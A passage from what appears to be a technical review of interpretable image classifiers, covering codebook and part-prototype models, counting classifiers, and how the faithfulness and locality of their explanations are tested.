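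The ConvNeXt version of PIP-Net classified 84.3% of birds and 88.2% of car models correctly. The clearest comparison with an unmodified network is on PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes, where PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%.

These classifiers can also give an image a score near zero for every class. When Nauta and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a PIP-Net trained on pets accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Each patch's memberships must add up to 1, so an unfamiliar image can score near zero only if its patches belong to codes with little or no weight, or if their memberships are spread thinly over many codes.

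Nauta and colleagues state that PIP-Net does not count features, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in how often a feature occurs, such as nests with one egg and nests with three.

### ProtoQuant

ProtoQuant keeps PIP-Net's head but leaves the backbone untouched. In the first of two stages, Janusz and colleagues fit a codebook to the backbone's features, typically with ten codes for every class. The loss is

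L = (1/N) Σ ‖sg[z] − c_q(z)‖²

where the sum runs over N patches, z is a patch's feature vector and c_q(z) is its nearest code. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient" and tells the training procedure to treat z as fixed. Only the code can move, and the loss is lowest when each code is the average of the vectors assigned to it, as in ordinary clustering. To discourage unused codes, Janusz and colleagues start with codes that are as close as possible to right angles to one another. In a space of 768 dimensions, at most 768 codes can be exactly at right angles, so with thousands of codes this can only be approximate.

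The second stage trains the head on the labels. Each patch receives a membership in every code:

p_k(z) = exp(cos(z, c_k) / α) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, c_j) / α)

with α = 0.1. The formula in the paper multiplies by α where this one divides. That is probably a slip, because the paper also describes smaller values as sharper, which is true only of division. Multiplying by 0.1 would make all the memberships nearly equal. The remaining steps, the maximum over the image and the non-negative weights, are the same as in PIP-Net.

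Even with division, the softmax can spread a patch's membership across many codes. Suppose a patch has a cosine of 0.9 with one of 2,000 codes and 0.3 with all the others. The best code's membership is only 17%, because the other 1,999 small shares add up. The model therefore uses the hard choice of a nearest code to train the codebook, but predicts from the patch's full feature vector. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on ProtoQuant, accordingly rate ProtoQuant as only partly discrete.

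Its accuracy is close to that of the unmodified networks, shown here in brackets:

| Backbone | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.5% (84.5%) | 88.2% (89.0%) | 88.0% (89.0%) | 95.4% (92.8%) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% (88.4%) | 92.6% (92.4%) | 91.2% (92.0%) | 97.0% (97.1%) |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9% (86.9%) | 91.0% (89.9%) | 89.8% (89.8%) | 95.0% (96.4%) |

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, ProtoQuant scored 77.9% with ResNet-50 (80.9% for the unmodified network), 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large (84.1%) and 80.1% with the transformer ViT-B/16 (80.7%). Few earlier part-prototype classifiers worked on ImageNet. One exception is *InfoDisent* (Struski and Tabor, 2024), which also keeps the backbone frozen but uses no codebook. It rotates the feature space, then combines each channel's strongest positive and strongest negative value in the image. Its weights are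 non-negative, but a channel can still count against a class because the channel's value can be negative. In the comparison by Janusz and colleagues, InfoDisent came within 0.1 points of ProtoQuant on ConvNeXt-Large but reached only 67.8% on ResNet-50.

Accuracy comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within a single paper. Struski and Tabor report 83.8% accuracy for the unmodified ConvNeXt-Tiny on cropped bird photographs, while Janusz and colleagues report 88.4%. PIP-Net's 84.3% is above the first baseline and well below the second, so part of ProtoQuant's lead over PIP-Net on birds may come from a better backbone.

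### What hard counts would cost ProtoQuant

The ablations on codebook size contain a result that matters more for counting classifiers than for ProtoQuant itself. To check a codebook, Janusz and colleagues replace every feature vector with its nearest code and pass the codes to the network's original head. They describe this type of head as an average over all positions followed by a linear layer. The average of the codes depends only on how often each one occurs, so the class score is a weighted sum of counts. The weight of a code is the score that the linear layer gives it, divided by the number of patches. (ConvNeXt networks normally rescale the averaged vector before the linear layer, so for them the sum holds only up to a factor that varies between images.)

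| Codes | Original head on nearest codes | ProtoQuant's head |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| 32,000 | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| 128,000 | 87.8% | 87.4% |

These figures are for bird classification with ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scored 88.4% unmodified. With 4,000 codes, hard assignment and counting together lowered accuracy by one percentage point, even though the head had not been retrained for the codes. ProtoQuant's own head does better with 500 codes, and Janusz and colleagues suggest that the codebook filters out noise. A simpler explanation is that this head, unlike the original, was trained on the codes.

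Explanations that use thousands of codes are long, so Janusz and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest weights for each class. With a codebook of 3,000 codes, accuracy on birds fell from 87.8% to 77.5% with 20 codes per class and to 67.2% with ten, apparently because the evidence was spread over many codes. Fine-tuning after pruning brought the ten-code version back to 86.1%. But this fine-tuning also moves the codes to improve classification, so a code may no longer be the average of the patches that first defined it.

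The second pruning step deletes codes that have no weight for any class. This should change the predictions, because every code appears in the denominator of the membership formula, so deleting some increases the memberships of the rest. The claim that the predictions stay identical is true only if the deleted codes remain in the softmax.

### A classifier that counts lung tissue

*Bag-of-Visual-Words for Spatial Mapping of Lung Adenocarcinoma Growth Patterns* (Ardan, Oreiller and Müller, 2026) describes a classifier that uses real counts to map the growth patterns of a common lung cancer on microscope slides. A pathologist recognises these patterns from the arrangement of cells over a wide area, and one slide often contains several.

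One method cuts each region of a slide into 36 square tiles and passes them through a frozen network pretrained on tissue images. Clustering the tiles of 168 labelled regions gives a vocabulary of 6 to 18 visual words. The method assigns each tile exactly one word and describes the region by its histogram of words. Because the network processes each tile separately, a tile's word cannot depend on the pixels of neighbouring tiles.

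In the last step, Ardan and colleagues compare histograms instead of using a linear head. They average the histograms of the labelled regions for each of five growth patterns and for normal tissue, then give a new region the label of the closest average histogram. They measure closeness by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions. This distance is a sum with one term per word, so it can be explained exactly in terms of words, but the terms are not proportional to the counts. Suppose a word makes up a quarter of the average histogram for one pattern. In a region of 36 tiles, the word adds 0.125 to the distance if no tiles have it, nothing if nine do, and 0.03 if eighteen do. The first nine tiles thus bring the region closer to the pattern and the next nine move it away, so no tile has a fixed contribution.

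Ardan and colleagues tested the method on 87 patients. The best version separated tumour from healthy slides with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.974. A support vector machine that used averaged features and no vocabulary reached 0.987. The method's balanced accuracy varied erratically with vocabulary size, from 0.955 with 8 words to 0.765 with 12 and 0.974 with 16, so the best figure is partly due to a lucky choice of size.

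The histograms appeared better than the support vector machine at telling high-grade from low-grade tumours, with a balanced accuracy of 0.729 against 0.678. Only 19 patients had high-grade tumours. The reported rates imply that the histograms correctly identified 14 of them and the support vector machine 9, but that the histograms also mislabelled 19 of the 68 low-grade patients, while the support vector machine mislabelled 8. The support vector machine scored slightly higher on macro-F1, which also takes false alarms into account. It had the advantage of training on patients from the same group, while the visual words came from other patients.

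### How much information does one code lose?

Replacing a patch's feature vector with a single code discards information. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, by Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), measured the loss by having a language model answer questions about images from the codes alone. The average score over eight benchmarks was 51.2 with one code per patch, chosen from 16,384, and 64.0 with eight codes per patch. The loss was mostly in fine detail. The score rose from 51.3 to 71.6 on questions about text in photographs, but only from 40.5 to 43.1 on MMStar, a more general test.

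More codes per patch help so much because they add far more bits than a larger codebook does. One choice among 16,384 codes carries 14 bits, and doubling the codebook adds only one more, which may be why ProtoQuant gained so little from codebooks larger than 4,000. Eight codes per patch carry 112 bits. Zou and colleagues matched the original continuous features with a new method and 16 codes per patch.

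A counting classifier could use several codes per patch and still be linear, since each patch would add one to several counts. But the explanation would be harder to read. In residual quantisation, the method behind the eight-code result, each code describes what the previous ones missed, so the second code has no meaning without the first.

The evidence is more encouraging for recognising objects, which needs less detail than reading text. Bubeck and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their tokenizers' features before and after discretisation. They found no measurable difference for methods with an explicit codebook, while the rounding methods lost 0.02 to 0.05 on scales where 1 is perfect. These results don't settle how much counting reduces accuracy, because the classifiers also received the position of every code, and each tokenizer had learned its features together with its codes.

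DisParQ loses the least accuracy on ImageNet from making features discrete. It gives each position exactly one of 1,024 concepts, allows at most 16 concepts per image, and adds a second discrete code for how each concept looks in that image, such as the type of a wheel. A linear classifier on the result scored 83.2%, against 83.4% for the frozen backbone. But Pardyl and colleagues placed a transformer, a network that mixes information from all positions, between the codes and that classifier. The class score is therefore no longer a sum over codes or patches, so DisParQ lacks the guarantee that motivated codebook classifiers.

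### Which designs are linear in counts?

A classifier that is strictly linear in counts must assign one code to each patch, count the codes and apply a linear head to the counts, as the 2004 classifier of Csurka and colleagues does. None of the newer designs below does all three in its final form. The scores of BagNet, Nakka and Salzmann's network and the averaging version of NeuroView are linear in averages, so they can be written as exact sums over positions, though each layer in NeuroView has its own grid. The scores of Learnable Visual Words, PIP-Net, InfoDisent and ProtoQuant are linear in maxima, so they can be written as exact sums over features but not over patches. The lung classifier uses counts, but its scores are not linear in them.

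The accuracy column gives one representative result for each design, with the unmodified network or nearest available comparison in brackets. "No limit" means that the design does not restrict the receptive field.

| Design | Assignment | Pooling | Receptive field | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csurka and colleagues, linear version | hard | counts | region around each detected point | either sign | about 85% on seven classes |
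| BagNet | no codes | average | 9, 17 or 33 pixels | either sign | 87.6% top-five on ImageNet at 33 pixels (VGG-16: 90.1%) |
| Nakka and Salzmann | soft | average | no limit | either sign | 87.95% on CIFAR-10 (87.54%) |
| NeuroView | no codes, squashed unit outputs | maximum or average | varies by layer | either sign | 93.1% on ten scene classes (93.7%) |
| Learnable Visual Words | soft | maximum | no limit | either sign | 73.8% on dogs (79.0%) |
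| PIP-Net | soft, trained to be nearly hard | maximum | no limit | zero or positive | 85% on PartImageNet (91%) |
| InfoDisent | no codes | strongest positive and negative values | no limit | zero or positive | 67.8% on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (80.9%) |
| ProtoQuant | hard for training the codebook, soft for prediction | maximum | no limit | zero or positive | 77.9% on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (80.9%) |
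| Lung tissue classifier | hard | counts | one tile | no linear head | 0.974 balanced accuracy for tumours (0.987) |
| DisParQ | hard | transformer | no limit | no linear head on counts | 83.2% on ImageNet (83.4%) |

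## How can an explanation that is exact on paper still be tested?

A classifier with a linear head can always display contributions that add up exactly to the class score. Deleting an important code from the count vector and measuring how far the score falls is not evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the score always falls by exactly that code's contribution. An informative test has to change the image or the trained weights and run the network again.

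### Why deleting a code is circular

In the nine-patch example, stripes have a count of 4 and a zebra weight of 0.9. Setting the count to zero lowers the zebra score from 4.7 to 1.1, a fall of 3.6, which is 4 × 0.9. The same holds for any code:

S_c(n) − S_c(n with n_k = 0) = w_c,k × n_k

The right-hand side is the contribution shown in the explanation, so the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the explanation. The result would be the same if the "stripes" code responded to fence bars, or if the flank patches got their code because of the grass around them.

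Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. Their method, EZPC, explains CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It describes an image by its activations on thousands of phrases, such as "has feathers", and computes each class score as a sum with one term per phrase. Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. As causal evidence, they subtracted the largest terms from the score and measured the fall. It averaged 0.031 for one term and 0.226 for ten, which is just the average combined size of the terms they subtracted.

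They also found that subtracting the ten largest terms changed the label of 16.9% of 5,000 images, while subtracting ten random terms changed the label of 1.4%. This gives some idea of how widely the evidence is spread over the 4,751 phrases. But in any sum, the largest terms matter more than random ones, whatever the terms mean. EZPC's top phrases for one picture of the sea included "a hammock", although the picture shows none. Subtracting that term would still lower the score by exactly the stated amount.

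Another measurement compares two separate computations, which can disagree. EZPC's sum gave the same label as CLIP for 92.9% of images when there were 100 classes to choose from, but for only 72.4% when there were 1,000.

Deleting concepts is also a less circular test when the concepts only approximate the features that the classifier uses. Akash compared two sets of concepts for the same frozen ResNet-34, one tied to words from the start and one learned from the features alone. Both preserved the classifier's labels almost perfectly, but concept deletion revealed a difference between them. The first set scored 0.902 and the second 0.507, where higher is better. Because the test removed concepts from the network's features and not from the photograph, it can't show which pixels produced those features.

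### Deletion and insertion curves

In the most common test on images, the tester ranks the pixels or patches by the importance the explanation gives them. The tester then replaces them with filler, starting with the most important, and records the probability of the class after each step. Plotting this probability against the fraction removed gives the deletion curve. If the ranking is good, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels or patches in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

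Papers often differ in how they compute their scores, as well as in the method they test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a larger deletion area is better.

For a codebook classifier, these curves test both the sum and the link from regions to counts, because the backbone processes the altered image. If a flank patch received the code for stripes only because of the pixels around it, painting over the patch may barely change the score, and the curve will show that. But the curves don't test what the codes mean. If the "stripes" code actually responds to enclosure bars, removing the bars lowers the zebra score, as the explanation predicts.

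The curves also depend only on the order of the contributions, so a display that assigns three patches 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 points gets the same curve as one that assigns them 9, 0.4 and 0.1.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists three choices that affect the results: the size of the pieces removed, the filler that replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct class. The filler is a particular problem for codebook classifiers.

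### A hole in the image also gets a code

Because a codebook classifier also gives a painted-over patch a code, the measured effect depends on the filler. Suppose the nine-patch classifier has a fourth code, "road", for smooth grey surfaces, with a zebra weight of −0.6. Suppose also that the backbone processes each patch separately. The explanation credits each striped patch with 0.9 points. Replacing one of them could have these effects:

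| Filler | Nearest code | Zebra score | Fall from 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat grey | road | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| blur | grass | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| black | hoof | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| copy of a neighbouring striped patch | stripes | 4.7 | 0 |

The explanation is exact, but none of the measured effects equals 0.9. An effect would equal 0.9 only if the filler's code had a weight of zero.

Flat grey at least preserves the order of importance, because it changes every patch's code to "road". The score then falls by 1.5 for a striped patch, 1.0 for a hoof and 0.7 for grass. Blur may not preserve the order, because its result depends on the original patch. If a blurred hoof becomes smooth grey, its code changes to "road" and the score falls by 1.0. Blurring a striped patch lowers the score by only 0.8, so the test would rank the hoof above the stripes and penalize a correct explanation.

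The problem is worse with real backbones, because a grey square has sharp edges that can change the codes of neighbouring patches. The training images may also not have included such squares, so the network's output may reflect the unfamiliar square as well as the loss of the stripes. ROAD reduces this problem by filling each missing pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports results with both ROAD and a flat average colour, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also uses two fillers. A ranking of methods that holds under several fillers is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

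### How much the filler and the network matter

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measured how much these choices matter for networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Each image is a small map of working and defective chips. They explained three of the networks with Grad-CAM. For the fourth, ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They then calculated the deletion area with two fillers: zero, which is the value of the background around the wafer, and a blurred copy of the image. Lower values are better:

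| Network and explanation | Zero filler | Blur filler |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny is far ahead with the zero filler, but with blur it is third of four and ResNet18 is best. Jia and colleagues suggest that a blurred cluster of defects still looks defective, so a map that marks the cluster precisely scores worse with blur. They conclude that a faithfulness score describes the combination of network, explanation method and filler, not the explanation method alone.

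They also applied one method, RISE, to all four networks. RISE hides random parts of the image, 4,000 times in this experiment, and rates pixels as more important if the network's probability tends to be high when they are visible. Its deletion areas with the zero filler were between 0.091 and 0.130 for every network, so most of the differences in the first column come from the explanation methods. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the deletion test does.

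That advantage did not hold for photographs of manufactured products, where Jia and colleagues trained each network only once. On the three networks explained with Grad-CAM, RISE had deletion areas between 0.709 and 0.938, while Grad-CAM's were between 0.413 and 0.671. Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny had a deletion area of 0.770, higher, and therefore worse, than Grad-CAM's on any of the other three networks, yet its maps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked. The network may have relied on something other than the defects, or the filler may have distorted the score, and the deletion area alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

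### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that avoids the problem of unfamiliar holes by training a new network on images that contain them. The tester explains every training and test image, replaces the pixels ranked most important with a fixed value, and trains the new network on the altered images. If the explanations were good, this network should be much less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels removed. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several explanation methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

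ROAR measures a different classifier from the one being explained. Suppose the original zebra classifier used only stripes and its explanations correctly highlighted them. A new network trained on images without stripes could learn to recognise zebras by their hooves just as accurately, and the correct explanations would fail the test. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label, since a zebra-shaped grey area identifies the animal quite well. ROAR thus tests whether the highlighted regions contain information about the label that is hard to replace, which is only indirect evidence about the link from regions to counts. Retraining a codebook classifier would usually also produce new codes and weights, which the original explanation does not describe.

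### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced another kind of test, which leaves the image unchanged. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and computes the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it depends little on what the network learned. A related test compares the explanation with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. Some heat-map methods were insensitive to the weights or the labels.

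Randomising a codebook classifier's linear head would be as circular a test as deleting a code, because the contributions are calculated from the head's weights and must change with them. Randomising the backbone is more informative, especially if the tester then fits a new codebook to the random features. If the display still groups the same patches on the zebra's flank, the grouping may reflect simple contrast in the photograph rather than anything the backbone learned. This test examines the link from regions to counts and, to some extent, the meaning of the codes.

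However, passing the test proves little. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 produced nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every map, whatever the defect. On DenseNet121, the blob usually appeared in a lower corner. Such a map depends on the network and would probably change if the weights were random, so it could pass the test even though it contains almost no information about the image.

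### Comparing claimed and actual effects

The deletion curve does not depend on the sizes of the contributions, but another test uses them. The tester removes one region at a time, records the fall in the class score, and restores the region before removing the next. The result is the correlation between these falls and the contributions given in the explanation. Many studies use a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.

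In the nine-patch example with a flat grey filler, the correlation is perfect because every fall equals the patch's contribution plus 0.6. This assumes that the backbone processes each patch separately. If a real codebook classifier gets a low correlation with a filler that always receives the same code, patches probably influence each other's features. The test therefore checks the link from regions to counts, though changing only the surroundings of a credited patch checks it more directly.

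The test's main flaw is that it treats each region's effect as independent of the others. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant (Janusz and colleagues) use maximum pooling, so removing one of four equally striped patches changes nothing. An explanation that correctly attributes the prediction to the code for stripes can therefore score poorly.

### FunnyBirds: parts that can be removed cleanly

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unnatural holes by rendering cartoon birds with removable parts. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Fifty of the 2,592 possible combinations, chosen at random, serve as species. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary between images. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

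The program removes a beak by rendering the same scene without it, so no grey square is left in the image. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training images, so that the network would be trained on birds without beaks too. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training procedure counts them all as equally correct.

Removing the beak still replaces it with whatever now shows in its place, either the head or the background. But this is a natural comparison between a bird with a beak and the same bird without it.

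The benchmark converts every explanation into an importance for each of the five parts, usually by adding up the heat map inside the part's outline. It then calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness** measures whether the explanation finds the parts that matter. Keeping only the parts marked as important should preserve the label, and removing them should change it. The marked parts should also be enough to identify the species, and they should not include parts or background objects whose removal has little effect.
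- **Correctness** is the test of claimed against actual effects. It rescales the rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation.
- **Contrastivity** uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image. The explanation for each species should give more importance to the parts that this species shares with the bird.

A part or object counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%. A weakness of this threshold is that adding the same constant to every class score can change which parts count as unimportant, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, a fall from 4.7 to 4.5 is about 4%, so the part counts as unimportant. If all class scores were 3 points lower, the same fall would be from 1.7 to 1.5, or about 12%, and the part would count as important.

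### Do classifiers interpretable by design do better?

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The table shows a selection, with the average of the three scores in the last column. The first three explanations are built into the classifier, and the others are post hoc:

| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
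| BagNet, its own patch scores | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network, its own heat map | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet, its own prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
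| ViT-B/16, RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Training pushes a B-cos network's weights to align with the important parts of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients over a series of steps from a blank image to the actual one.

BagNet has the highest average, which is encouraging for classifiers that add up evidence from small patches. Its lead is modest, though. The best post hoc combinations reach 0.86, and training the same network twice changed the average by up to 0.039 in the cases that Hesse and colleagues checked. The average also depends heavily on the network. Grad-CAM averages 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on ViT-B/16.

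BagNet's correctness score of 0.76 is more surprising, because its patch scores add up exactly to the class score. The 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.52, and RISE on ViT-B/16 does slightly better. Each patch score belongs to a 33-pixel square that often extends beyond the outline of a part, so BagNet may credit some of the part's evidence to its surroundings. Removing a part also reveals the body or the background, which brings its own evidence, and BagNet's scores don't measure the part relative to whatever lies behind it. Hesse and colleagues found that all the methods they tested had trouble with correctness, and they suggest that a single importance score per region may be too simple to describe these networks.

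ProtoPNet's explanation is also part of its decision process, but its average score is lower than that of every post hoc method except LIME. LIME gets zero for correctness and contrastivity because it marks regions only as important or unimportant. ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so removing the parts it credited most tended to matter least. This may be partly because the conversion into part importances gives every part inside a prototype's box the same credit. Hesse and colleagues warn against close comparisons between different types of explanation.

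But the boxes themselves were often poor. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched to a prototype, only 51% touched a part that also appeared in the prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird that the program could remove, and 18.5% contained four or five of the parts. This check matters for what the prototypes mean, because someone who sees a beak in the example patch will assume that the classifier found a beak in the new image.

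Janusz and colleagues report an average of 0.73 for ProtoQuant, the highest of three part-based classifiers, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. However, Integrated Gradients scores 0.81 on the ResNet-50 and 0.82 on the ViT-B/16 they used, which Hesse and colleagues had already trained. On this benchmark, a post hoc method therefore describes the ordinary networks better than ProtoQuant's built-in explanation describes ProtoQuant. One possible reason is that ProtoQuant's maximum pooling can hide the effect of removing a part.

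All these scores come from classifiers trained on cartoon birds. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures and found that the results hardly changed, but still recommend additional tests on natural images. FunnyBirds can show whether a type of explanation works under controlled conditions, but it can't establish that the explanation works for a particular classifier trained on photographs, because removing a part from a photograph means putting something else in its place.

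## Does the evidence credited to a patch come from that patch?

In most codebook classifiers, each patch's contribution to the class score is exact, but the patch's feature vector can contain information from anywhere in the image. The evidence credited to a patch may therefore come from elsewhere. Most measurements of this leakage come from part-prototype classifiers, which have the same problem because they also take evidence from single positions in a feature map.

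### How information moves between positions

In a convolutional network, each 3-by-3 convolution spreads information between neighbouring positions. On a 7-by-7 grid, three such layers in a row bring information from every position to the centre, and six bring it from one corner to the opposite corner. Many networks have dozens of layers, so the vector for a patch on the zebra's flank can depend on the whole photograph.

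A transformer needs only one layer, because self-attention connects every patch with every other. Leaving out some details, it replaces the vector z_j of patch j with

z_j + Σ_i a_ji v_i

where v_i is a transformed copy of patch i's vector and the weights a_ji add up to 1. Suppose a grass patch gives most of its weight to the flank. Its new vector may then be closer to the code for stripes than to the code for grass. The classifier counts one more striped patch, and the display outlines a piece of grass and credits it with 0.9 points for "zebra". The arithmetic is correct but the location is wrong.

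*SAP-ViT* (2026) describes this gap between where evidence is credited and where it comes from, for classifiers that apply a linear head to a transformer's last-layer patch vectors. A codebook reduces how much information leaked from other patches reaches the head, because each patch passes on only its code, but one wrong code is enough to credit evidence to the wrong patch.

### Correct labels do not keep evidence in place

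Training on labels doesn't necessarily ensure that the evidence credited to a patch comes from that patch. A backbone could have an extra last layer that moves every patch's vector to the mirror-image position. The counts, class scores and training error would all stay the same, because the linear head ignores where the vectors are. But if the zebra stood on the left, the display would outline the grass on the right.

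Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, prove a related result for ordinary vision transformers. These usually classify from a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches. To interpret individual patches, researchers often apply the classification head to the patch vectors too and map the resulting scores. Schaffer and colleagues analyse a toy transformer with one attention layer, and an "image" with one object among random background values. They prove that infinitely many settings of the weights compute the optimal classifier with identical class scores but different maps. The object patch scores higher than the background on average in some settings and lower in others, and in the limit the average difference vanishes.

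A simple construction that fits their theorem explains why. Let u_n be the evidence for a class at patch n. Attention adds up the evidence from all patches and multiplies it by a number α, and the head divides by α and takes the logarithm. The class token's score is log Σ u_m, whatever α is. A patch's vector also keeps its own evidence, because each layer adds its input to its output, so the head gives the patch the score log(Σ u_m + u_n/α). If the object has evidence 8 and two background patches have 1 each, the scores are:

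| α | Class score | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| −1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 |

All three patterns also occur in real networks. Schaffer and colleagues measured how often the patches on an object scored higher, on average, than the background. For 19 of 25 transformer classifiers, the object scored higher in at least two thirds of the images. For four others, which also classified accurately, it scored higher in less than a third, and for one of these, DeiT-S/16, in only 1.4%. For all 26 networks trained to match images with text, including CLIP, most maps were inverted, with the background scoring higher than the object.

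The proof doesn't apply directly to a codebook classifier's sum, because a codebook classifier computes its class scores from the patches, while the patch scores in the toy model don't affect the decision. But ProtoQuant can take its patch vectors from a frozen transformer that was originally trained with a loss on only the class token's output, and that training didn't require a patch's vector to describe what is at that patch's location.

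### The spatial misalignment benchmark

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test for leakage by changing only the surroundings of the highlighted region. For each bird photograph, they find the prototype (the learned example part) with the strongest match and draw a box around the top 10% of its activation map. They then change the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, using the network's gradients to find changes that weaken the match. If the evidence came only from inside the box, these changes would not affect the match.

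Four measures describe the damage:

- **Activation change** is the relative fall in the prototype's strongest match, in percent.
- **Location change** is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by their combined area.
- **Rank change** is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that overtake the attacked one.
- **Accuracy change** is the fall in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

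In the table, the first four rows are from Sacha and colleagues and the other four from Janusz and colleagues, who ran the benchmark on ProtoQuant in 2026. (Their paper also lists ProtoTree, but mostly with ProtoPNet's figures, apparently by mistake.)

| Classifier | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
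| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 87.9%, 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 85.2%, 84.9% |
| ProtoViT, transformer | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 85.4%, 82.8% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 83.7%, 67.2% |

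In ProtoPNet, changes outside the box removed almost a quarter of the activation that the explanation places inside it, which is clear evidence of leakage. ProtoQuant scores much better, and Janusz and colleagues describe its prototypes as highly stable.

### A stable activation need not be local

If changing only pixels outside the box causes a large fall in activation, this proves that the match depends on those pixels. A small fall doesn't prove that the match is independent of them, because the attack may have missed a damaging change, or the outside evidence may be spread too widely for small changes to remove it.

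The comparison between ProtoQuant's two backbones points to the second explanation. The transformer version is about a hundred times more stable, although self-attention lets every patch influence every other in each layer. Janusz and colleagues attribute the difference to the stability of global attention. If they are right, the activation change is low because mixing produces a vector that combines evidence from the entire bird, and changing any one part of the photograph does little to alter it.

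ProtoQuant's design may also hide changes, because its activation is the highest membership anywhere in the image. If the attack weakens a code at one position but another position matches equally well, the activation stays the same and the box moves. This would fit the 0.07% change in activation and the 20.30% change in location, although Janusz and colleagues attribute the location change to inaccurate methods of visualising prototypes.

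The size of the activation change also depends on how a classifier scales its similarities. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet was just as robust without its special training losses, and suggest its similarity function is the main reason. If ProtoQuant's code multiplied the cosine by 0.1, as the published formula does, a drop in cosine from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower the membership by only about 6%.

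Under attack, InfoDisent's strongest feature barely changed in strength or position, but the model's accuracy fell by more than 16 points, which is another reason for caution. The attack targets one feature, and the label also depends on the others.

### Parts that absorb other parts

A more direct test is to look for information about one part in another part's features. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues did this in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026). They passed whole photographs through frozen transformers and averaged the patch vectors within each part of a bird, such as the head or the wing. They then trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes of all the parts from each part's average. Their measure, part specificity, is the average precision with the correct part minus the average precision with the wrong ones.

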